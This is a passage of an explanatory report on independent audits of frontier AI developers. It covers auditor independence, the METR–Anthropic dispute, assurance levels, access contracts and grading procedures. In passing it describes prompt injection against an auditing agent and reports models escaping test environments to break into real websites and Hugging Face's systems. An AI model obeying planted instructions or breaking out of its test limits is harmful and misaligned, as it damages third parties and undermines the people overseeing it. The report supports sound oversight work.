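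Choosing respected auditors doesn't secure their independence if the company still sets the terms. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approved of all four but pointed out that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

### Past work, future jobs and friends

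People find it hard to criticise controls they helped to design. METR once prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as their models became more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. This conflict is fairly mild because METR did not write each company's policy, but METR might still be slower to conclude that the whole approach is mistaken than an auditor who had no part in it. Bak-Coleman describes a more direct conflict, in which a researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and is listed as a contributor to the document OpenAI published about GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

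The usual way to prevent auditors from reviewing their own work is to keep anyone who worked on a control off the team that audits it. A firm that advised the company should wait some years before auditing it.

Staff who move between developers and auditors create a similar difficulty. The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. METR answered "No" for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman objects that a correct answer could leave out something so important. He also found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the move.

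The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods before people audit a former employer or join a company they have audited. Long bans would exclude many qualified people, because much of the relevant expertise is inside a few developers. A reasonable compromise would be to have auditors disclose every relevant job from the past four years, and to exclude them from auditing a company that they left within the past year or that is considering hiring them.

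A company's rivals may also have a stake in the result. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but requires only disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Audits would benefit from a rule that two American heart associations apply to guideline panels. Members with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. In an audit, a person with such a tie could help gather evidence but not decide the conclusion.

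Social ties are harder to police than financial ones because they leave no payment records. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test for such cases is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in the assessment after reading the full details. The test is sensible, but someone outside the organisation should apply it, because people are poor judges of how their own friendships look.

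### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Most readers of an audit cannot investigate the auditor's finances and personal relationships, so accreditation gives that job to a specialist body. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, including on impartiality, for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Anyone who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore check who issued it and whether an accreditation body has assessed that issuer against ISO/IEC 42006.

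ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover how a model behaves when tested, so an accredited certifier may have no one who can find a model's dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A reader could then see, for example, that an auditor is qualified to judge information security but not misuse.

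They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. Congress created that board in 2002, after false accounts at Enron and WorldCom damaged confidence in company audits. The non-profit inspects accounting firms and can penalise them, and listed companies help fund it through a compulsory levy. The AI version would set standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

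Such a body could address several of these problems, since it could see an auditor's contracts and repeat some of its work. It would also need staff with expertise in frontier AI, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool that auditors and developers hire from. Until it exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

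### Grading independence

Simply calling an auditor independent leaves out much of this detail. The UK government's toolkit, for example, mentions testing by people independent of the project team but doesn't specify how independent they should be. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. Its protocol is meant for audits of AI agents and audits that use agents.

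| Grade | Party: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what do the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit? | Evidence: who could have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, guardrails and tools | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, but some shared tools or hosting | The company that runs or hosts the agent, because it controls the logs |
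| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | Nobody unnoticed after the record is made, because it is signed and has an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, or the auditor uses fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Nobody unnoticed even while the record is made, short of breaking the protected hardware that produces it |

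The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 overall if they relied on the agent's own account of what it did. An internal audit team that reports to the board doesn't quite fit the scale, since it has its own reporting line but belongs to the same organisation.

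The substrate column is the least familiar. Auditors increasingly use AI to read logs and judge answers, and an AI auditor from the same model family as the auditee is likely to miss the same faults. If *n* auditors miss faults with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, they are worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors are worth less than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth roughly two independent votes.

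The main example is a hypothetical agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery records, and flags any that don't match. The company's internal auditors use a second agent from the same model family to repeat the comparison from the provider's logs. This audit scores 1 for party, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so it scores 0 overall. A supplier could hide an instruction to ignore a mismatch in a note that the first agent reads, and the same note would probably fool the second agent. An operator could also rewrite the logs without either agent detecting it.

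Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how often this audit would reveal such a hidden instruction after the first agent missed it. They assume that 90 per cent of each agent's misses come from causes that make both agents fail, so the second agent catches just under 10 per cent of what the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds, which lowers the estimate to 5.9 per cent. The audit would never detect rewritten logs or secret cooperation between the two agents.

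In this model of auditing, the choice of tools can matter more than who employs the auditor. An outside firm with a different AI model from the auditee's, a fixed set of matching rules and protected records would find and report between 77 and 90 per cent of faults, depending on the type. An internal team with the same independent tools and protected records would find and report 52 to 60 per cent. An outside firm that used the auditee's model family would find and report 90 per cent of rewritten logs, but only 9 per cent of each of the other three types of fault.

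Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the main inputs themselves, so these percentages illustrate the argument rather than measure real audits. The overall grade also obscures an audit's strengths, because the internal team with excellent tools gets only a 1. Auditors would do better to publish all three grades. If the landlords appoint and pay their auditor, and the contract guarantees access, the audit could get a 3 for party. It would still get a low grade for substrate if the auditor used the model that runs the repair assistant to search the tenants' conversations.

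### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to that of employees. He compared the arrangement to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority over the company.

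The complaint about closeness concerns, first, the social ties that METR disclosed. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to as well under accounting rules. The complaint also concerns money. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, funded the organisation from which METR split off and a programme at the research institute RAND that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient Giving's own main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

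METR states publicly that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, names many of its donors, and undertakes to report any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges counts these as payment, since they are worth a lot of money. The tokens may also lead METR to rely on a company's model when assessing that company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens Anthropic supplied for its autumn assessment mostly to analyse data. If it used Claude to do this, any blind spot in Claude could have carried over into METR's assessment of Anthropic.

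Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's conditions for evaluators in October. They need expertise in testing frontier models, should hold no equity in Anthropic, and should not depend on it financially or operationally. There is little doubt about METR's expertise, and it takes no money from Anthropic. It is harder to call METR operationally independent, because its team works inside Anthropic and needs the company's permission to be there.

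METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. This is a strong objection to having METR monitor the whole company, but a small team can still answer a narrow question well.

The evidence on METR's closeness to Anthropic is mixed. The two organisations have real ties, and an accountancy regulator would not wait for proof that such ties had changed a finding before acting on them. But METR has criticised Anthropic in public, including in an October 2026 review that found the company's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. This counts against the idea that METR approves whatever Anthropic does.

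Gyges's strongest point is about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). In the autumn assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The agreement let METR tell readers about the removals but not restore the evidence.

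METR describes its role more modestly than Amodei's comparison suggests. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its reports are better read as evidence from a skilled outsider with unusual access. To resemble a bank supervisor, METR would need access that Anthropic could not withdraw, and it would need to report to somebody with power over Anthropic. GovAI recommends clear routes for embedded assessors to escalate their concerns. If such a route ended at Anthropic's board, the company could still ignore the warning, so for serious dangers the route would have to lead to a regulator.

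## Agreeing how deep the audit goes and what the auditor may see

An auditor with no stake in the result can still learn very little if the company gives it access only to a chatbot. Before work starts, the auditor and the company need to agree how much confidence the audit should give its readers and what the auditor must see to provide it. They should put this in a contract, because a company that expects unfavourable findings may otherwise start refusing the auditor's requests partway through.

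### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They run from AAL-1, a short check of one system, to AAL-4, in which auditors continuously watch a whole company for signs of deception.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
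| Access | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements; an organisation chart | Some internals of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; past incidents; interviews across departments | Full internals of every model; training data; detailed logs; any process, decision or relevant employee | The same, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and short-notice inspections of buildings |
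| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; document review | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checking that customers use the model the auditor tested | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Several independent teams; checks built into the chips; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself |
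| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment; abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; undisclosed systems | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised chip supplies | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
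| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Automation could lower the costs, but auditors might spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments beginning soon. By December 2026 METR had worked inside two developers, each time on a narrow question, so it is still unclear whether anyone can carry out an AAL-2 audit of a company's wider practices.

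The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor looks for mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor also looks for lies. AAL-4 is for readers who want still more assurance in a very high-stakes case because they expect the company to exploit every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for AAL-4 from the verification of arms control treaties, and they suggest it could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

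AAL-1 is a low standard, and some other fields would not call work at this level an audit. Brundage and colleagues still recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI because it is better than relying only on a company's own claims. They want the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon, and suggest that this group could be defined as companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

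### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips claims that it carried out no undisclosed large training run last quarter. The auditor first has to define "large", and settles on 10 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The developer's chips could supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days.

At AAL-1, the company gives the auditor a signed statement that there was no such run. Testing the company's chatbot does not help, because the chatbot would not use a secret model. The auditor can report only that the company made the statement.

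At AAL-2, the auditor also gets the company's records of computing use. The listed projects add up to 203 million chip-hours, which leaves 13 million unexplained, enough for a large run. Maintenance logs show that broken chips account for 9 million of these. The remaining 4 million are below the threshold, so the records are consistent with the claim. This check could catch an honest mistake, such as a research team that forgot to register a project. But the company wrote the records, and it could have labelled a secret run "customer traffic". The auditor would notice only if that entry was in the sample.

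At AAL-3, the auditor has tamper-evident measurements taken from the chips as they run. Training a model uses chips differently from answering customers' questions, so it is much harder for a company to mislabel one as the other. If the monitoring works, the auditor can now conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded the threshold. A company could still hide a run by tampering with the monitoring or by having a partner do the training on chips the auditor does not know about.

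At AAL-4, the chips produce proof of what they have run, and auditors take some apart to look for tampering. Inspectors visit data centres at short notice, and employees can earn a reward for reporting computing power that is missing from the records. The company would need a method that the designers of these checks had not thought of to hide even a fairly small run.

### Kinds of access

The assurance level indicates how far to trust a conclusion, but a contract has to specify what the auditor will see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three depths of access to a model. The report came out of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

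With query-only or "black-box" access, the auditor sends prompts, reads the answers and gets basic documentation. Partial internal or "grey-box" access might add the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or let the auditor train the model further on their own examples. Full internal or "white-box" access includes the model's weights, its internal calculations as it answers, and its training data.

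An auditor who can only query a model has weak support for a favourable conclusion, because a model that cannot write a cyberattack may give the same poor answer as one that is holding back during the test. An auditor with partial access could train the model on a few good answers, and a sudden jump in performance would suggest that it already had the ability. The auditor may also need a version without guardrails, to see how much harm the model could do if the guardrails failed.

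Evidence about the organisation comes from other sources, each with its own weakness.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies, risk assessments, minutes of release decisions | What the company decided, and on what grounds | Staff may not do what the documents require |
| Logs | Automatic records of what systems and their users did | Whether a safeguard operated on a particular day | Someone may have edited them or never switched them on |
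| Compute records | Which projects used which chips, and when | Models missing from the company's list | Project labels may be wrong |
| Staff interviews | Employees' accounts of how work is really done | Rules that people routinely skip | Employees may fear for their jobs or not know the whole story |

The EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no agreed interpretation of sufficient access, and do not offer one themselves. GovAI proposes that auditors who work inside a developer should see what employees who do similar risk assessments can see. The company has already decided what those employees need, so it would be hard for it to argue that the same material is irrelevant to an auditor. Under this proposal, the company could refuse further requests only if it gave the auditor a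 specific reason.

When an organisation buys an AI system, the developer holds some of the evidence an auditor needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes this upstream information from downstream information about how people use the system, which the deployer may never have collected. The paper cites the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits.

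The paper recommends laws that would make developers share upstream information with people who evaluate deployed systems. Buyers can negotiate access without waiting for such a law. A public agency, for example, could refuse to sign a purchase contract unless the supplier agreed to answer an auditor's questions within, say, ten working days. Such an agreement is much harder to get once the agency depends on the product.

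### Keeping the company's secrets safe

Developers have good reason to worry about what auditors see, such as a model's weights and training methods. Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
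|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Even letting an auditor query a model carries some risk, because somebody who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of it. The ability to change a model is the most dangerous type of access overall.

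The ratings come from published research, known incidents and workshops with experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google supported the project, and people from frontier labs took part in the workshops, so the companies that control access helped describe the dangers of granting it. A bigger limitation is that the matrix covers only the risks of granting access. Before a company uses it to turn down a request, the auditor should write down which conclusion the refusal would prevent the audit from reaching.

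Working on site is one way to reduce the danger, because the auditor uses the company's own machines and the company can limit what leaves the building. GovAI considers this safer than remote access to the same material, though auditors on site may also overhear secrets unrelated to the audit. It suggests vetting and supervising auditors and keeping them away from other work.

The auditor can also limit which of its staff see confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. Staff practise deflecting awkward questions and keep a log of slips and near misses. Merging companies can use a similar arrangement, the "clean team", whose members see both firms' secrets but take no part in decisions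 where that knowledge would create a conflict.

In a secure computing environment, the auditor can test the model without being able to copy it, and the company cannot see the tests, which it might otherwise train the model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, on chips with a protected area for calculations. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

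The contract also has to specify who is liable if something goes wrong. An auditor should be liable for carelessly leaking a secret, but it also needs protection from being sued over an honest finding that hurts the company's share price. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They propose a "safe harbour", which is legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The safe harbour would need limits, or neither the auditor nor the developer might be liable when somebody gets hurt.

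### Attacks on auditors, and accidents in their tests

An auditor that works with several developers is an attractive target for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers, who had no access to sensitive data, was running AI agents on a personal server when a software fault disabled the server's login. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal its API key, a code that gives access to a developer's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The extra usage did not stand out because METR was used to running huge tests, and there was no bill to reveal it because the credits were free.

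In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally introduced a vulnerability that exposed unpublished data, including some outputs from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the vulnerability. METR believes the attackers never exploited it.

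The stolen key gave access only to models that were already public, which suggests that keeping sensitive access separate limited the damage. But METR had published an account of its security measures only weeks before the theft, and it held a SOC 2 Type I certificate. That certificate covers how an organisation's controls are designed on a given date, not whether staff follow them afterwards. A developer should therefore ask an auditor both what its rules are and how it enforces them.

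Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control in their scheme, including multifactor login and credentials that expire automatically. The scheme includes a security assessment of evaluators before they get access, but auditors also need technical duties of their own, because no developer could have secured a METR researcher's personal server.

The models under test can cause trouble too. OpenAI (2026) described a test by the security company Irregular in which a model was supposed to break into a fictional target. Irregular had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site instead.

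In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not spell out how they could use it. It later found 19 cases in which agents had gone beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. In response, OpenAI reviewed what it asks of outside testers, including how they isolate tests, handle credentials and decide when to stop.

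### Terms to settle before work starts

A contract cannot foresee every dispute, but it can settle the most likely ones while the company still wants the audit to go ahead.

| Term | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Plan | The question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed, in writing before any test |
| Scope changes | The auditor may follow up unexpected findings; the record gives the reason for each change and its effect on the budget |
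| Deadlines | How soon the company must answer a request, and when late evidence counts as refused |
| Protection of tests | The company will not view, keep or train on the auditor's tests without consent |
| Accidents | How the auditor isolates dangerous tests, when it must stop, whom it tells and who pays for damage |
| Right to publish | The auditor may publish by a set date, whatever the result |
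| Redaction | Which kinds of information the company may remove, and who settles disagreements |
| Withdrawal | When either side may end the audit, and what the auditor may then publish |
| Refused access | How a refusal affects the conclusion |

Auditors who must stick to a narrow plan may miss the company's worst problem, but if they can depart from it freely, they might run tests until something looks bad. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* sensibly proposes letting auditors explore beyond the plan but having the report separate the planned tests from the later ones. Readers can then treat a surprising result from the later tests as a lead that needs confirmation.

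A redaction right lets the company remove information from the published report. GovAI wants it to cover only sensitive information, so that a company cannot delete a finding merely because it is embarrassing. The auditor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a removal affects the conclusions. For example, an auditor might let the company remove a server's address, but not the fact that the server had no password.

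The terms for withdrawal are the part of an audit agreement that people are most likely to forget. A company that expects a bad result may end the audit early and blame a disagreement over the timetable. The auditor should therefore have the right to announce that the audit ended, who ended it and what work was unfinished. The auditor also needs the right to resign, since a company might otherwise advertise an audit that it has made impossible to carry out.

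Publishing the agreed terms would help readers judge the audit's result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compared twelve evaluation projects but had to rely on outward signs of their access and independence, because the contracts were confidential.

### What to conclude when the company says no

A company with something to hide would usually prefer a result of "not assessed" to "failed", so auditors who treat every refusal as neutral give it a reason to refuse. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to count a refusal against the company, known as drawing an adverse inference, when it withholds evidence without adequate justification.

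They cite two accounting standards as precedents, the IAASB's ISA 705 and the American AS 3105. Those standards are milder than the phrase "adverse inference" suggests. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion or declines to give any opinion. The accountant needs evidence that the accounts are wrong before saying so. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* is closer to this practice, since it treats a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" as a valid result.

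How the auditor treats missing evidence should depend on why it is missing. If a company never kept logs of what its agents did, the auditor can report that as a failure of control. If privacy law prevents the company from handing over customers' conversations, it should offer an alternative, such as a sample with the names removed. The paper proposes an independent arbitration authority to decide whether the alternative is good enough. Since this authority is only a proposal, the contract should name somebody to make that decision.

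A flat refusal with no good reason is different. If the developer that denied running any secret training will not show its compute records, the auditor should not say there was a secret run, because it has not found one. But the report can state prominently that the company refused to provide the evidence most likely to settle the question, and that readers should not rely on its denial. The report should not give the company a favourable overall conclusion that depends on the denial being true.

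### Do four grades fit real audits?

The AAL scheme fits the claim about training runs well, because each level gives the auditor more evidence on the same question and makes it harder for the company to deceive the auditor. It fits whole audits less well, because an audit can examine one risk in depth and another barely at all.

METR's first assessment inside a developer, in March 2026, is hard to match to a single assurance level. According to GovAI, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Three weeks is typical of AAL-1, but AAL-1 does not include such access to internal systems. The assessment also provided little information about Anthropic's other risks.

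In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Working on site gave them more access than AAL-1 provides, but they could not query the model involved, which even an AAL-1 auditor can normally do.

No single grade would describe either assessment well. AAL-1 would understate the importance of finding real weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, while a higher grade would suggest that METR had examined much more of the company than it did. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and accept that some audits will focus on particular areas. They also suggest choosing higher levels for the risks that worry people most, which implies that one company could have different grades for different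 risks.

Hurel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by describing access as a profile of seven types, such as model outputs, training data and computing hardware. An auditor can have a different depth of access to each. A profile is more accurate than a single grade, but it describes what the auditor could see rather than how far to trust the conclusion. It is also harder to use in a rule, because a government buyer can ask for "an AAL-2 audit" in one line but would need a page to specify seven types of access.

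Auditors should give an assurance level to each claim instead of to the whole audit. An auditor might give AAL-2 to the claim that monitors catch agents trying to copy model weights, and AAL-1 to the claim that there was no secret training run. A buyer could then require AAL-2 for the few claims it depends on. As with any narrow audit, the report would also have to list the important claims the auditor did not examine.

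## Gathering the evidence and grading it

An auditor who has access still has to turn interviews, files and test results into a conclusion that a second auditor could check. Kim and colleagues published a complete procedure for this, which they tried on the housing tool. It consists of a responsibility matrix, interview questions, the maturity matrix and a report template. When they asked experts for similar procedures, most named ones that companies keep private.

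The procedure suits a system with a specific purpose better than a general-purpose model. The tenants' repairs assistant that the hypothetical company sells to landlords would be a good candidate.

### Whom to ask about what

The auditor first finds a named person for each of six roles.

| Role | What the person does | A question from the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Sets goals and policies | "Did you formally assess the value of this AI system?" |
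| Designer | Turns the organisation's problem into a technical one and plans how people will use the system | "How did you translate the real-world problem into an AI problem?" |
| Developer | Prepares data and trains models | "How did you handle missing values?" |
| Deployer | Pilots the system and fits it into existing work | "How do you know when to roll back the model?" |
| End-user | Uses the system's output at work | "How do you use the output of the model to make a decision?" |
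| Affected community | Lives with the consequences, or speaks for people who do | "How do you think this model can impact you?" |

One person can hold several roles. At a company with 200 staff, the same engineer might have designed, built and launched the repair assistant. If so, the auditor should find out whether anyone else checked her work. The end-users are the landlords' repair coordinators, who act on the assistant's urgency ratings. The tenants are the affected community, and the auditor should preferably contact them through a tenants' association, because the company would probably suggest tenants who are satisfied.

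The auditor then draws up the responsibility matrix, with the roles down the side and the stages of the system's life across the top. The stages are deciding what problem to solve and how to express it as a technical task, collecting and preparing data, choosing and training a model, testing it, and putting it to use and monitoring it. Each cell records how much responsibility a role had at that stage. Kim and colleagues left the cells empty because the answers differ between systems, but some are predictable. For example, the auditor needs to ask a developer, but not a repair coordinator, detailed questions about training the model.

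The matrix is most useful for finding work that nobody did. Kim and colleagues asked everyone the same general questions about every stage, including what they were responsible for and who should own the key decisions. Suppose the product manager says the engineers watch for wrong urgency ratings, the engineers say landlords would report them, and the landlords assume the company checks. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but the auditor can compare them and see that nobody is watching for wrong ratings.

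### Interviews that give the auditor something to check

Interviewees receive definitions of the roles and stages in advance. The protocol divides its questions into main questions and follow-ups, which the interviewer may not have time to ask. The follow-ups include "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" and "How does the model perform across different groups?" An auditor concerned with risk should ask both early on, because they are too important to miss.

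Many of the questions invite a general description. A deployer asked how she knows when to roll back the model (return to an earlier version) may just recite the policy. It helps to ask next about the most recent rollback: when it happened, who decided on it, and where to find the message announcing it. The auditor can look up a dated case and put the same questions to a second person who was there. If the company has never rolled anything back, the auditor can ask for a drill.

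Interview questions also have to be worded to suit the person. Kim and colleagues explained terms such as "value proposition" to less technical interviewees by referring to their own project. A tenant may have no opinion about "the model" but can easily say whether the assistant ever misunderstood a repair request and what happened next.

### Separate grades for process and outcome

The auditor interviews people and collects the system's data, models and source code, along with the documentation for every stage. The source code includes the code that analysed the test results, since a mistake there can make a bad model look good.

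The auditor then uses the maturity matrix to grade 41 practices as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each practice gets one grade for process (how the team went about it) and one for outcome (what came of it), making 82 grades in total. Here is a shortened version of the row on responding to harm:

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team has not considered how to respond if the model causes harm | There is no system for detecting harm or turning the model off |
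| Basic | The team has considered some responses but missed others, such as turning the model off | There is a rollback procedure, but it "may not have been tested", and nothing detects harm automatically |
| Intermediate | The team has planned for the likeliest and most serious situations, and its options include turning the model off | People have assigned roles, the procedure has passed a test, and there are automatic alerts |
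| Industry-leading | The team has planned for "a sufficient number of different possible situations" | The same, with alerts in real time and logs of incidents and decisions |

Suppose the repair company has a written plan for wrongful refunds and missed emergencies, and the plan includes switching the assistant off. Its process is graded intermediate. But in an unannounced drill, the person on duty takes 40 minutes to switch the assistant off, and nobody had ever tried before. Its outcome is therefore graded only basic. Separate grades show that the company needs to practise its plan, while a single grade would not show whether it needed practice or a better plan.

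The report template bases process grades on interviews and outcome grades on collected material, but this division is too strict. An auditor who followed it could grade a company's planning entirely on what its staff said, even though the minutes would show whether the planning meeting took place. Interviews also provide evidence about outcomes, because a repair coordinator knows whether the company's guidance is useful.

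Two careful auditors could also interpret the matrix differently, because it uses many vague words such as "sufficient", "some" and "most". They can limit the problem by grading separately and writing down the evidence for each grade before comparing notes.

The row on whether the team took account of stakeholders' input needs correcting before anyone uses it. For four of the five stages, the top outcome grade is defined as one where all of that input "has not been incorporated". This is obviously a slip, but an auditor who applied it literally would give the top grade to a company that ignored all its stakeholders.

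### From 82 grades to one conclusion

Each stage's conclusion depends on its lowest grade. If the auditor could not grade a practice for lack of access, the conclusion for that stage is "inadequate access". Otherwise, a single lagging grade puts the stage below the baseline, and a single basic grade limits it to the baseline. A stage follows best practice only if all its grades are intermediate or better. The system as a whole gets the worst conclusion of any stage, and inadequate access counts as the worst.

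Here is how the rule would work on an invented set of grades for the repair assistant.

| Stage | Number of grades | Lowest grade and reason | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem | 18 | Intermediate: the company compared the assistant with its phone line, but looked only briefly at other options | Best practice |
| Data | 18 | Basic: nobody has a schedule for deleting old messages | Baseline |
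| Choosing and training the model | 14 | Basic: the company tried two models and cannot justify its choice | Baseline |
| Testing | 12 | Intermediate: the company tested the assistant against the phone line, but not against the other model | Best practice |
| Deployment and monitoring | 20 | Lagging: repair coordinators have no guidance on using the urgency ratings | Below baseline |
| Whole system | 82 | Lagging | Below baseline |

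If the company wrote basic guidance for the coordinators, the whole system would meet the baseline. To reach best practice, the company would also have to set a deletion schedule, justify its choice of model and get better at switching the assistant off.

The rule stops a company from hiding one bad practice among 81 good ones, but it treats every practice as equally important. A company that keeps no notes on how it chose its model gets the same overall result as one that has no plan for injuries. The rule is also very strict when there are so many grades. If each grade independently had a 2 per cent chance of being lagging, 81 per cent of systems (1 − 0.98<sup>82</sup>) would fall below the baseline. Real grades are not independent, so the true figure would differ. Readers comparing two organisations will learn more from the grades for each practice than from the overall conclusion.

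A company can also obscure a known failing by withholding other evidence. Suppose the repair company still has no guidance for coordinators and also refuses to show the auditor its training data. The overall conclusion changes from "below baseline" to "inadequate access", although the auditor already knows about a serious failing. A careful reader would notice the failing in the template's table of every grade, but the auditor should also list the lagging grades beside the overall conclusion so that other readers see them.

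Both systems in Kim and colleagues' pilots would have been graded "inadequate access" if the rule had been applied strictly, because the researchers collected no data, performance records or documents. The rule also has no grade for practices that do not apply, such as the original training of the model that the repair company downloaded. An auditor should decide which practices to leave out before grading starts, and name them in the report.

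### Checking one kind of evidence against another

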